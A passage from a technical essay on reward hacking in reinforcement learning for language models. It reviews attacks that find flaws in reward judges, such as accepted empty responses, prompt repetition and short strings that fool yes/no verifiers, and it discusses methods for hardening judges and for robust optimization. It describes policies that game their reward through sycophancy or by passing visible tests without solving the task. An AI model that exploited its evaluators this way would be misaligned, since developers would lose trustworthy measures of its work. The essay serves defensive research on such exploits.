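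Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models that scored near the top of RewardBench. Four people compared 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which attack had produced them. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the response that people considered worse higher than the other one.

| Target judge | Synonym swaps | Over-optimized policy | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
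| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each judge had a different flaw. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B model to gibberish in the middle of long text, and the 340B model to text without punctuation.

Language models were unreliable substitutes for human raters. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of Adv-RM's successes against the 70B judge, while the human raters confirmed 83%. DeepSeek-R1 instead overcounted successes, accepting 56% of synonym swaps against the Skywork judge compared with the human raters' 20%. The language models saw more prompts than the human raters, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

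### What a trained attacker proves

These results show that an edit test can miss serious flaws in a judge. Each of the three judges had one that an ordinary chat model could learn to exploit through reinforcement learning. Edits caused some ranking errors, but they did not show how bad a response could be and still score well.

A trained attacker has the opposite problem, because its reward favors bad responses. With $\lambda = 10$, lowering the second judge's score by one standard deviation adds as much reward as raising the target's score by ten. An ordinary policy has no such incentive, and in the example above it would choose the good response. Bukharin and colleagues found that their over-optimized policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM's 100% therefore means that some training run can reach a flaw, and the 1.3% is closer to what to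 expect from an ordinary run.

The developer can narrow the gap by checking how likely the attacks are under the reference policy. They can count how often sampled responses trigger the flaw or, if that is too rare to measure by sampling, compute an attack's total log-probability. A single text's log-probability can understate how likely the policy is to trigger the flaw, because many other texts may trigger it too.

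### Retraining the judge on its attacks

To harden the judge, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary response that the target had scored above average, and labeled the attack as worse. Like the penalty on edits that Tamber and colleagues used, this needs no human labels, but it assumes that the attack is worse. That assumption looks safe for extreme cases, because disagreement between the two judges had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among Adv-RM's responses. Among ordinary responses, the correlation was only −0.05, so the same method could not label those.

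They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new judge from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the final judge kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a standard judge. Two language models and the 70B reward model evaluated these policies, so the evaluators could share some of the final judge's mistakes.

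When the experiment used exact gold scores, hardening the judge only slightly raised the best gold score a policy reached. Most of the benefit was that the gold score no longer fell afterwards. A developer with reliable gold checks could get much of that benefit by stopping training early, so hardening is most valuable when gold scores are scarce or slow. An accuracy test would barely have shown the benefit, since the hardened judge scored 84.0% on RewardBench and the standard one 83.3%.

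Adv-RM took 672 GPU hours, three times the 224 hours of ordinary training. The two attackers took 384 of the additional 448 hours, and retraining the judge twice took the other 64. Using more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the trained policies worse, probably because the attacks were too similar and the judge overfitted to them.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains the attacker and the judge together. The attacker rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution. It gets a reward of +1 if the new step is wrong and the judge accepts it, 0 if the judge catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The two take turns, with five updates each. Half of the judge's training examples are correct steps, and the other half are wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the attacker. The earlier versions are included so that the judge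 does not forget old attacks.

Solvers guided by this judge were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than solvers guided by the best existing judge of this type. But the solvers sampled at most five candidates for each step, so the judge's guidance could make a step at most five times as likely as it was without the judge. Juneja and colleagues did not train a policy against the finished judge, so the gain is only weak evidence of how the judge would perform as a reward.

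### Flaws that the second judge shares

Adv-RM cannot find a flaw that both judges have, because the second judge will not give the response a low score. Bukharin and colleagues list this as a limitation. This limitation matters for ordinary biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, which two judges trained on similar data are likely to share.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM on biases of this kind. Their own method trains an attacker they call the Hacker against a frozen judge, together with a detector that reads the judge's internal activations. The Hacker earns the judge's score plus a bonus for fooling the detector. The detector then stays fixed while an ordinary policy trains on the reward

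$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\; a(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

where $a$ is the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward.

For comparison, they also retrained the judge on the Hacker's responses and used it without the detector. The table gives results for a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible tests without solving the coding problem.

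| Reward | Sycophancy | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Original judge | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Judge retrained on Adv-RM's attacks | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Judge retrained on the Hacker's attacks | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original judge with the detector | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM reduced the problem, but much of it remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remainder to biases that both of Adv-RM's judges learned from the same data. The table is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two attackers also differ in other ways. Changing the attacker accounts for only 4 to 5 points, while the detector accounts for a further 7 points of sycophancy and 14 of gaming.

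The gated reward penalizes a suspicious response only if the judge's score is positive. If the score is −2 and the detector's estimate is 0.1, then with $\gamma = 1$ the reward rises to −0.2. A judge trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so a developer would have to shift the scores before using this formula.

### Searching among likely strings

Testing a judge takes less compute without an attacking policy. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searches only among short strings that a language model is likely to write, and keeps those that a yes/no judge accepts as answers to mathematics problems. It measures likelihood by perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability per token. The strings have perplexities between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for attacks that follow the judge's gradient.

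A string can have a low perplexity and still be too rare for a policy to sample. A seven-token string has a probability of one in 10 million if its perplexity is 10, and one in $10^{14}$ if its perplexity is 100. Perplexity averages over tokens, as per-token log-probability does. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, per-token log-probability predicted exploitation poorly, and total log-probability did much better. The probabilities also have to come from the policy that will be trained, but the search used other models.

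The headline success rates also need careful interpretation, because they count a problem as vulnerable if any string in a large pool works on it. By that measure, more than 90% of the problems that the judge had handled correctly were vulnerable in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. For one 70-billion-parameter judge, the top-ranked string worked on 33% of problems, the top 70 together on 71%, and all 936 on nearly 100%. A policy that settles on a single string would have a success rate closer to 33%. Success also fell when the string followed an incorrect solution instead of replacing it, to 58% on the most vulnerable judge and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

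To harden a judge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers to accept, and the rest were responses to reject, including discovered strings alone, strings inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers. One recipe sampled the strings without reweighting them, and another gave equal weight to nine kinds of string. The table gives the share of problems on which at least one string worked.

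| Judge and training | Strings from the judge's own model family | Strings from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, original | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Omni-Judge, sampled as they came | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Omni-Judge, nine kinds equally | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, sampled as they came | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, nine kinds equally | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Retesting Omni-Judge only on strings like those in its training would have made the first recipe look like a complete fix. The variety of the attacks mattered more than their number. Training on ten strings chosen to cover all nine kinds reduced the rate on other families' strings to 4%, while training on the ten most widely effective strings, which were presumably much alike, raised it to 98%. Each figure comes from one fine-tuning run, so the exact values may vary.

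### Running the reinforcement learning itself

Li and colleagues then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-30B as the reward judge, with and without hardening. They ran GRPO for 500 steps on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and repeated the run with ten random seeds. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers among the run's 8,000 responses.

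Five of 10 runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the hardened judge. The median number of wrong responses the judge accepted fell from 168 to 40. On GSM8K, an easier set, collapses fell from 3 of 10 to none, and the median fell from 86 to 17. The policies trained against the hardened judge were also more accurate, although the accuracy check is crude because it counts a response as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it.

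Ten runs per group are enough to show an effect but too few to rule out collapses in later runs. If hardening made no difference and five of the 20 MATH runs were going to collapse anyway, all five would fall in the unhardened group only 1.6% of the time. For the three collapses on GSM8K, that probability is 11%, so those counts are weak evidence without the medians. Even with no collapses in ten hardened runs, the true collapse rate could be as high as 26%.

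The policies mostly exploited a flaw that the string pool did not cover. Empty responses made up 88% of the wrong responses the original judge accepted across the two datasets. Hardening reduced the number of accepted empty responses from 11,594 to 74, even though Li and colleagues had built the training pool from non-empty strings. This is good evidence that the protection generalized, at least for one judge and one small policy.

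Two other judges behaved in ways that the string test would not have predicted.

| Original judge | MATH problems on which at least one string worked | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge | 99% | None |
| general-verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 |

Omni-Judge has a known weakness for strings that imitate chat formatting, but the policy never wrote any. It wrote empty, degenerate and ordinary wrong responses, and Omni-Judge rejected them all. Li and colleagues had planned to compare the two hardening recipes on this judge, but even the original judge did not collapse, so the runs could not show which recipe works better. The evidence for balancing the nine kinds therefore comes only from the string tests.

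The general-verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, resisted almost every string, but about half of the 8,000 responses in each run were false positives. When a response broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response. The strings for this judge and for Omni-Judge came from searches on other models, so searching on each judge directly might have ranked the judges differently. But a search for strings that flip a verdict is unlikely to reveal that a verifier completes unfinished responses.

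The starting policy also affects how many false positives a run produces. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy against the original Qwen judge produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives on MATH, all below the collapse threshold of 200. A larger policy solves more problems, so it gains less reward from exploiting the judge. There were no matching runs against a hardened judge.

A policy can reach the maximum training reward while its true score improves. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same policy for 150 steps against several imperfect verifiers and scored every response with an exact verifier. With a language model as the judge, the training reward reached 1.000 and the true score rose from 0.731 to 0.865, about as high as when the policy trained on the exact reward. With a verifier that rewarded only recall, the final training reward was 0.974, but the true score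 fell to 0.692 because the policy had learned to cite more items, which this verifier never penalized. Without the exact scores, the two runs would have looked much alike.

### New attackers against a hardened defender

A judge that withstands one attack may still fail against another. The best evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. It won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing well. Usually, it got KataGo to misjudge a group of stones that formed a loop. Human experts could learn and use the same trick.

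Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the attack to its training. The second alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original architecture caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defended system.

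| Defence | Win rate of an earlier attacker | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from the attack added to training | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% | 90% |
| Different network architecture | 2.5% | 78% |

Training the attacker in the first row took 8% as much compute as the defence, and training the one in the second row took 26% as much as the defender. The win rates are not directly comparable across rows because the games used different amounts of search, which is the looking ahead that the program does before each move.

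The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games against the defender from the nine rounds when that defender used a moderate amount of search. It won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. The defender had learned to handle particular attacks but not the general idea behind them. Most of the successful new attacks used another version of the loop, with differences that human players found trivial.

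Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute but finding new attacks takes a lot. In their nine rounds, attack used 18 times as much compute as defence. In Adv-RM, the ratio was 6 to 1.

The comparison with reward judges is imperfect. A Go attacker is trained only to win, and it can train for hundreds of GPU days. Tseng and colleagues also started their attackers from earlier ones, so they already tended toward the right kind of attack. A policy in training starts from ordinary behaviour, sees far fewer samples and can earn reward by doing its task well. But the Go attackers could query the defender without access to its gradients, much like a policy training against a frozen judge. I expect judges to hold up better against ordinary training than KataGo did against its attackers, but I don't expect them to withstand every new attacker.

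In their 2025 revision, Tseng and colleagues still found that no defence for Go withstood adaptive attacks. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on a reward judge, with several rounds of hardening followed by an attacker trained from a different starting point. Bukharin and colleagues stopped when their attack no longer worked, so it is unknown whether an attack using a different second judge or starting policy would have found more weaknesses.

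Li and colleagues repeated their search on the hardened judges and found no successful strings. They also repeated it on two other models with a different random seed, which gave 3,954 new strings. For the hardened Qwen3-30B, at least one new string worked on 10% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the earlier strings from other families. For Omni-Judge with balanced training, the rate rose from 10% to 12%. Part of the increase may reflect a larger pool of strings, since a problem counts if any string in the pool works on it. The hardened judges were still far better than the originals, but the first retest had understated Qwen3-30B's vulnerability.

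A repaired reward can also fail when training runs longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, then trained new policies on the results. It reports that the repairs mostly held up, even in longer runs. But in the glucose simulation, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair process had used.

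Updating the judge throughout training would keep the policy from optimizing against a fixed target, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the policy and the judge may then settle on a form of hacking that is harder to detect. This is another reason to take gold scores from outside the training loop. Beigi and colleagues instead froze their detector, reasoning that an ordinary policy is a weaker adversary than the Hacker. That is plausible, but given the Go results, it would be safer to train a new Hacker against the frozen detector before relying on it.

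### A testing order

The cheapest tests should come first, because a failure there saves the cost of the rest.

| Test | Approximate cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Feed malformed outputs to the software around the judge | No model training | It accepts an output that a stricter version rejects |
| Score trivial responses, such as empty or unfinished ones | A few hundred judge calls for each kind | The judge accepts them on many prompts, or scores them above the policy's average |
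| Audit exposure | Several thousand samples, with gold scores for those the judge accepts | One kind of wrong response earns reward repeatedly |
| Search among likely strings | Tens of thousands of judge calls | One string works on many prompts and is likely enough for the run to sample |
| Run pilots with the real policy | Five to ten runs, with gold scores throughout | The judge's score rises while the gold score stalls or falls |
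| Train an attacker | About as much as training a policy | People confirm that high-scoring responses are bad |
| Harden the judge and train a different attacker | Another attacker, plus retraining the judge | A new flaw, or a variant of the old one, still works |

For the first test, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a prototype that compares a faulty verifier with a strict one on mathematical answers, tool calls and small programs. The prototype looks for bugs such as taking the first number in a response as the final answer. These are ordinary software errors, and fixing them before training takes very little work.

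A judge that passes the string search should still go through the pilots, as the general-verifier's five collapses show. The number of pilots matters because collapse can depend on the seed. If half of all runs would collapse, five pilots have a 97% chance of including at least one collapse. If 30% would, five pilots have an 83% chance and nine have a 96% chance. At least one pilot should also match the length of the planned training. To compare two versions of a judge, at least one version has to fail in the pilots, or they will be as uninformative as those with Omni-Judge.

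The hardest case to interpret is a judge that passes every pilot but is beaten by a trained attacker. If the experience with Go carries over, delaying the policy's training until no attacker succeeds could mean waiting indefinitely. It is more practical to add the attacks to the judge's training data, watch for similar responses during the run, and repeat the pilots whenever the starting policy changes, since further fine-tuning can change which responses it tends to produce.

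## Placing the uncertainty in the judge instead of the response

Hardening removes some of a judge's flaws, but others remain. A developer can allow for them by changing what the policy maximizes. The developer decides how wrong the judge could be, which defines a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that might be the gold score. Training then looks for the policy that does best against the worst of them:

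$$\max_\pi \; \min_{r' \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r'(x,y)].$$

This approach, robust optimization over reward functions, defines a set of possible reward functions, $\mathcal{R}$, because a policy's responses aren't confined to a defined set. A norm-bounded attack keeps the judge fixed and varies the input within a ball, whereas this approach lets the policy write anything and varies the reward function within $\mathcal{R}$. If the gold score lies in $\mathcal{R}$, the policy's true average score is at least its worst-case average over $\mathcal{R}$, however far its responses are from any saved text.

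### What a certificate around an input covers

Certificates in the older literature concern the input. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a well-known method, randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. The method adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an input many times and takes the most common verdict. If a yes/no classifier gives that verdict with probability $p$, the smoothed verdict cannot change within a distance of

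$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$.

For text, the noise must be added to the embeddings. In the earlier example, the entries had a typical size of 0.01, and replacing a token moved its embedding by about 0.8. With noise of the same size as the entries, a verdict that survives 99% of the time has a certified radius of only about 0.023, too small to cover replacing even one token. Covering that change at the same $p$ would take noise about 34 times as large as the entries, which would obscure the text.

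A larger radius would not solve the main problem, because the certificate shows that a verdict is constant, not that it is right. If a judge accepts an empty response to a mathematics problem, a large radius only means that it does so reliably. The certificate also no longer applies once the policy produces a response outside the ball, as with the image certificates that Song and colleagues tested.

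### The worst reward that correlates with the judge

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the set by correlation. Write $\tilde r$ for the judge's score, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's responses. The set contains every reward function with the same mean and standard deviation on those responses and a correlation of $\rho$ with $\tilde r$. For a given policy, the worst of these functions has an average of

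$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] \;-\; \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2},$$

where the chi-squared divergence is $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2\big] - 1$.

Every function in the set equals $\rho\,\tilde r + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,u$, where $u$ has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with $\tilde r$. The adversary chooses $u$ to be low wherever the policy has raised probabilities. The policy's total shift has length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the part that follows the judge's score has length $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]$. The adversary can exploit only the remaining part, whose length, by the Pythagorean theorem, is the second square root in the formula.

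Suppose a yes/no judge accepts half of the reference policy's responses, and let $\rho = 0.4$. One policy gives only accepted responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy. Its average $\tilde r$ is 1 and its $\chi^2$ is 1, so the penalty is zero and the worst case is +0.4. Another policy always gives the same accepted response, one that the reference policy gives 1% of the time. Its average $\tilde r$ is also 1, but its $\chi^2$ is 99 and its worst case is −8.7.

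This penalty penalizes rare responses much more heavily than KL does. Always giving a response with reference probability $p$ produces a KL divergence of $-\ln p$ nats, but it raises $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to about $1/\sqrt{p}$. If a policy gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, its KL divergence can be as low as 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared penalty is about 9 standard deviations of reward. The adversary is unconstrained on responses the reference policy never gives, and the guarantee excludes policies that give them.

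Liu and colleagues tested the method in four simulations and one language model task, with five random seeds each. In the language model task, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the training reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the gold score. The comparison method, ORPO, optimizes the given reward directly but penalizes chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Scores are relative to the reference policy, which would score 0.

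| Task | Assumed $\rho$ | Gold score, ORPO | Gold score, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose control | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

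The max-min policies had the better worst case on every task, but the lower gold score on three of the five, including the language model task. Their worst cases are all negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that any of them improved on the reference policy, although the gold scores show that they did. An exact solution could not have a negative worst case, because the reference policy itself gets exactly 0. Incomplete training or errors in estimating the probability ratios could explain the negative values.

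### An entropic penalty on uncertain scores

The judge can also supply its own uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a judge that gives each response a distribution $p$ over scores. An ensemble can provide one. The developer trains several reward models, for example with different random seeds, and treats their scores as samples. An adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$ but has to pay $b$ per nat of divergence:

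$$\min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} \;=\; -b \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big].$$

The worst $Q$ has the same formula as the tilted policy, but with the sign of the exponent reversed. It multiplies the probability of each score $r$ by $e^{-r/b}$ and rescales, which shifts weight towards low scores.

A response that scores 2 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1 has a mean score of 1.4. With $b = 1$, the expectation in the formula is $0.9\,e^{-2} + 0.1\,e^{4} \approx 5.58$, so the robust value is $-\ln 5.58$, or about −1.7. The adversary has raised the probability of the bad score from 10% to 98%. A response that is certain to score 1 keeps its value of 1 and beats the uncertain one. If both responses are equally likely under the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the tilted policy favors the uncertain response by about 3 to 2 when computed from the means,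 and the certain one by about 15 to 1 when computed from the robust values.

Hahami and colleagues show that three existing ways of combining an ensemble are versions of this formula. Averaging the members is the limit of large $b$. Taking the lowest score is the limit of small $b$. Subtracting a multiple of the variance is exact for normally distributed scores, where the robust value is $\mu - \sigma^2/2b$. The same uncertain response shows how far this shortcut can be from the exact value:

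| $b$ | Exact robust value | $\mu - \sigma^2/2b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 1 | −1.72 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −3.77 | −14.80 |

At $b = 1$, the shortcut gives too high a value because it leaves out the distribution's skew. At $b = 0.1$, it gives a value far below −4, the lowest score the response can get.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because a distribution's shape is hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%. They also suggest setting $b$ equal to the KL coefficient $\beta$, so that developers have one less number to tune, though they note that the two can differ. When $\beta$ is very small, this default penalizes even slight disagreement heavily. At the value of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a standard deviation of 0.1 points among members would lower a response's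 score by 5 points.

The main text derives these rules without training a policy, so it doesn't show which one works best. The mathematics doesn't require pessimism either. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives the same formula with both signs flipped, which values the uncertain response at 1.9, above its mean. A developer chooses the pessimistic version because training will push a policy toward the judge's errors.

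### How easily a response's advantage changes sign

SignCert-PO, a method by Ono and colleagues, applies a certificate to the judge's weights. Training reinforces a response only if its advantage is positive, so the method computes how much the weights would have to change to flip the advantage's sign.

A typical reward model converts the prompt and response into a vector of features $h$, then computes the score as $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. With a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, response $j$ has advantage $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ changes $A_j$ by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

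$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, which gives the advantage's worst value over all changes to the judge of length up to $\epsilon$. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1, but their features are 2 and 5 units from the group's average. Their radii $\Delta_j$ are then 0.5 and 0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the first response gets a weight of 0.4 and the second a weight of −0.5. Training then makes the second response less likely, although the judge scored it above average.

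The adversary chooses a different change to the judge for each response. Ono and colleagues don't use a single worst judge for all responses because it would add the same penalty direction to every response's update, whether or not that response's score was reliable. Allowing separate changes makes the method more conservative, since a single judge may not have all of these errors at once.

The experiments used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions from AlpacaFarm. Each judge was the same size as its policy and was trained on comparisons labeled by a stronger model, which also supplied the gold score. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against reference responses.

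| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Three-judge ensemble with variance penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
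| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO also beat two other published methods in five of the six settings. The exception was Qwen 1.5B on summaries, where one of them reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time. An independent judge, Gemma 3 27B, ranked the Pythia 1B policies in the same order.

The 39-point gain with Pythia 1B comes mostly from avoiding a collapse. The ordinary run reached a win rate of 55.8% before it deteriorated, so stopping it at its peak would have left a gap of about 4 points. A developer needs gold scores to find that peak, but Ono and colleagues also used gold win rates to tune every method. Their main setting is $q$, the share of responses in each batch whose weight becomes negative, and it determines $\epsilon$. With Pythia 1B, the win rate was 20% at $q = 0.1$ and 60% at $q = 0.4$, so a developer without gold scores could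 easily choose a value that brings no improvement.

SignCert-PO does not replace a KL penalty. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Retraining the judge on the policy's own responses during the run was a strong alternative. In a single run, retraining raised the ordinary method to 57.6%, and combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%.

Most of the gain doesn't depend on the features, since a simpler version that weights responses only by the size of their advantage reached 54.3%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving less weight to responses that the judge scores close to the group's average. That helps with noise, but probably less with exploits. If the judge is confidently wrong, the advantage is large, the radius tends to be large too, and training reinforces the exploit almost in full. Ono and colleagues expect many exploits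 to have unusual features, which would shrink their radii, but in their measurements feature distance varied little between responses with high and low weights.

### When the set misses the gold score

None of these guarantees holds if the gold score lies outside the set. For example, a second version of the max-min method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and headway in traffic, and lets the adversary choose only the weights. Its policies' worst cases over this smaller set were +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulation. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the same policies with the features of the true reward, some of which had been missing in training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

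The size of the set is just as hard to justify. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $\rho$, and they picked the value that gave the best worst-case result. But a developer can estimate $\rho$ by collecting gold scores for a sample of the reference policy's responses. With 1,000 scores and a correlation near 0.4, the standard error is about 0.03. It is also safe to assume a correlation below the estimate, as long as the judge scores the trained policy above the reference policy's average. A developer can't measure the entropic $b$ or SignCert-PO's $\epsilon$ this directly.

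### When every judge makes the same mistake

Like the pair of judges in Adv-RM, an ensemble detects an error only if its members disagree about it. If every member gives a bad response a score of 3, the response's entropic value is 3 for every $b$. Ono and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which policies still exploited superficial features when all the members rewarded those features.

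In the Pythia 1B experiment, the policy trained against the ensemble ended up worse than the policy it started from, and one of its summaries was mostly the word "help". The ensemble's members were smaller than the single judge, but an ensemble of three full-size members did no better, at 5.9%. Liu and colleagues also found that an ensemble improved the gold score only slightly in their language model task. They suggest using such methods to build a better judge and then applying max-min training to it.

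Hahami and colleagues reply that the penalty is only as informative as the distribution it is computed from, and that developers should check whether the judge's stated uncertainty matches its errors. They suggest training on graded preferences instead of yes/no labels, and replacing the ensemble with a probability distribution over the judge's final layer. Neither step would reveal an error caused by the judge's features, such as when it represents a confident bluff and a correct answer in nearly the same way.

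### When pessimism blocks improvement

The chi-squared penalty depends only on how far probabilities have moved, so it treats a good new solution and an exploit alike if the reference policy almost never produced either. This is a serious drawback when the aim of reinforcement learning is to teach the policy something new.

SignCert-PO's results show a similar drawback. With Qwen 1.5B on summaries, raising $q$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the judge's accuracy on the policy's responses from 67% to 72%, but reduced the win rate from 66% to 54%, because the policy stayed where the judge was reliable and learned less. With 20 times the preference data for Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached 64%, while every setting of SignCert-PO did worse, at 43% to 56%. The size of that loss is uncertain because the judge had overfitted and these were single runs. But because $q$ is a fixed share, the method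 reverses that share of responses however good the judge is. Ono and colleagues say that the method does no harm when the judge is already reliable. Its largest gains came with little preference data, which they consider the most relevant case in practice.

The feature-based set is one way to address excessive caution. Its policies also had higher gold scores than the general max-min policies, 16.5 against 12.7 in traffic and 3.7 against 1.3 in the pandemic simulation. But the set is hard to apply to a language judge because nobody has a short list of features that add up to the quality of a response.

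Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, proposed a compromise. They maximize

$$\lambda\,J_{\text{nominal}} + (1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{worst}},$$

where $J_{\text{nominal}}$ is the usual objective under the best available judge and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the objective under the worst judge in an ensemble. They argue that a purely worst-case policy tends to be mediocre everywhere, depends heavily on how well the set is modeled, and wastes what a nearly correct judge could teach it. They report better results than ordinary training on several benchmarks.

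Suppose the best available judge scores a new kind of response at 2, another judge scores it at −4, and both score the familiar response at 1. Ignoring KL, always giving the new response is worth $6\lambda - 4$, so the policy adopts it only if $\lambda$ is above 5/6. In a small demonstration, Yan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.4, and at that value the policy would reject the new response. That is the right choice if the new response exploits the best judge, and the wrong one if it is a better answer that the second judge underrates. The developer needs a gold score to find out which is true.

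## Deciding whether robustness must cost accuracy

Pessimism about the judge can hold back a policy's improvement. Hardening the judge might have a drawback too, since a well-known theorem from image classification shows that a robust classifier sometimes has to be less accurate. If the theorem applied to reward judges, a developer would have to choose between a judge that grades ordinary responses well and one that withstands attack. A similar tradeoff does appear when the judge relies on something the policy can easily change, although the theorem does not carry over unchanged to a policy under a KL limit.

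### The theorem and its proof

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task with two equally common classes, which can stand for good responses ($y=+1$) and bad ones ($y=-1$). Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta = c/\sqrt d$.

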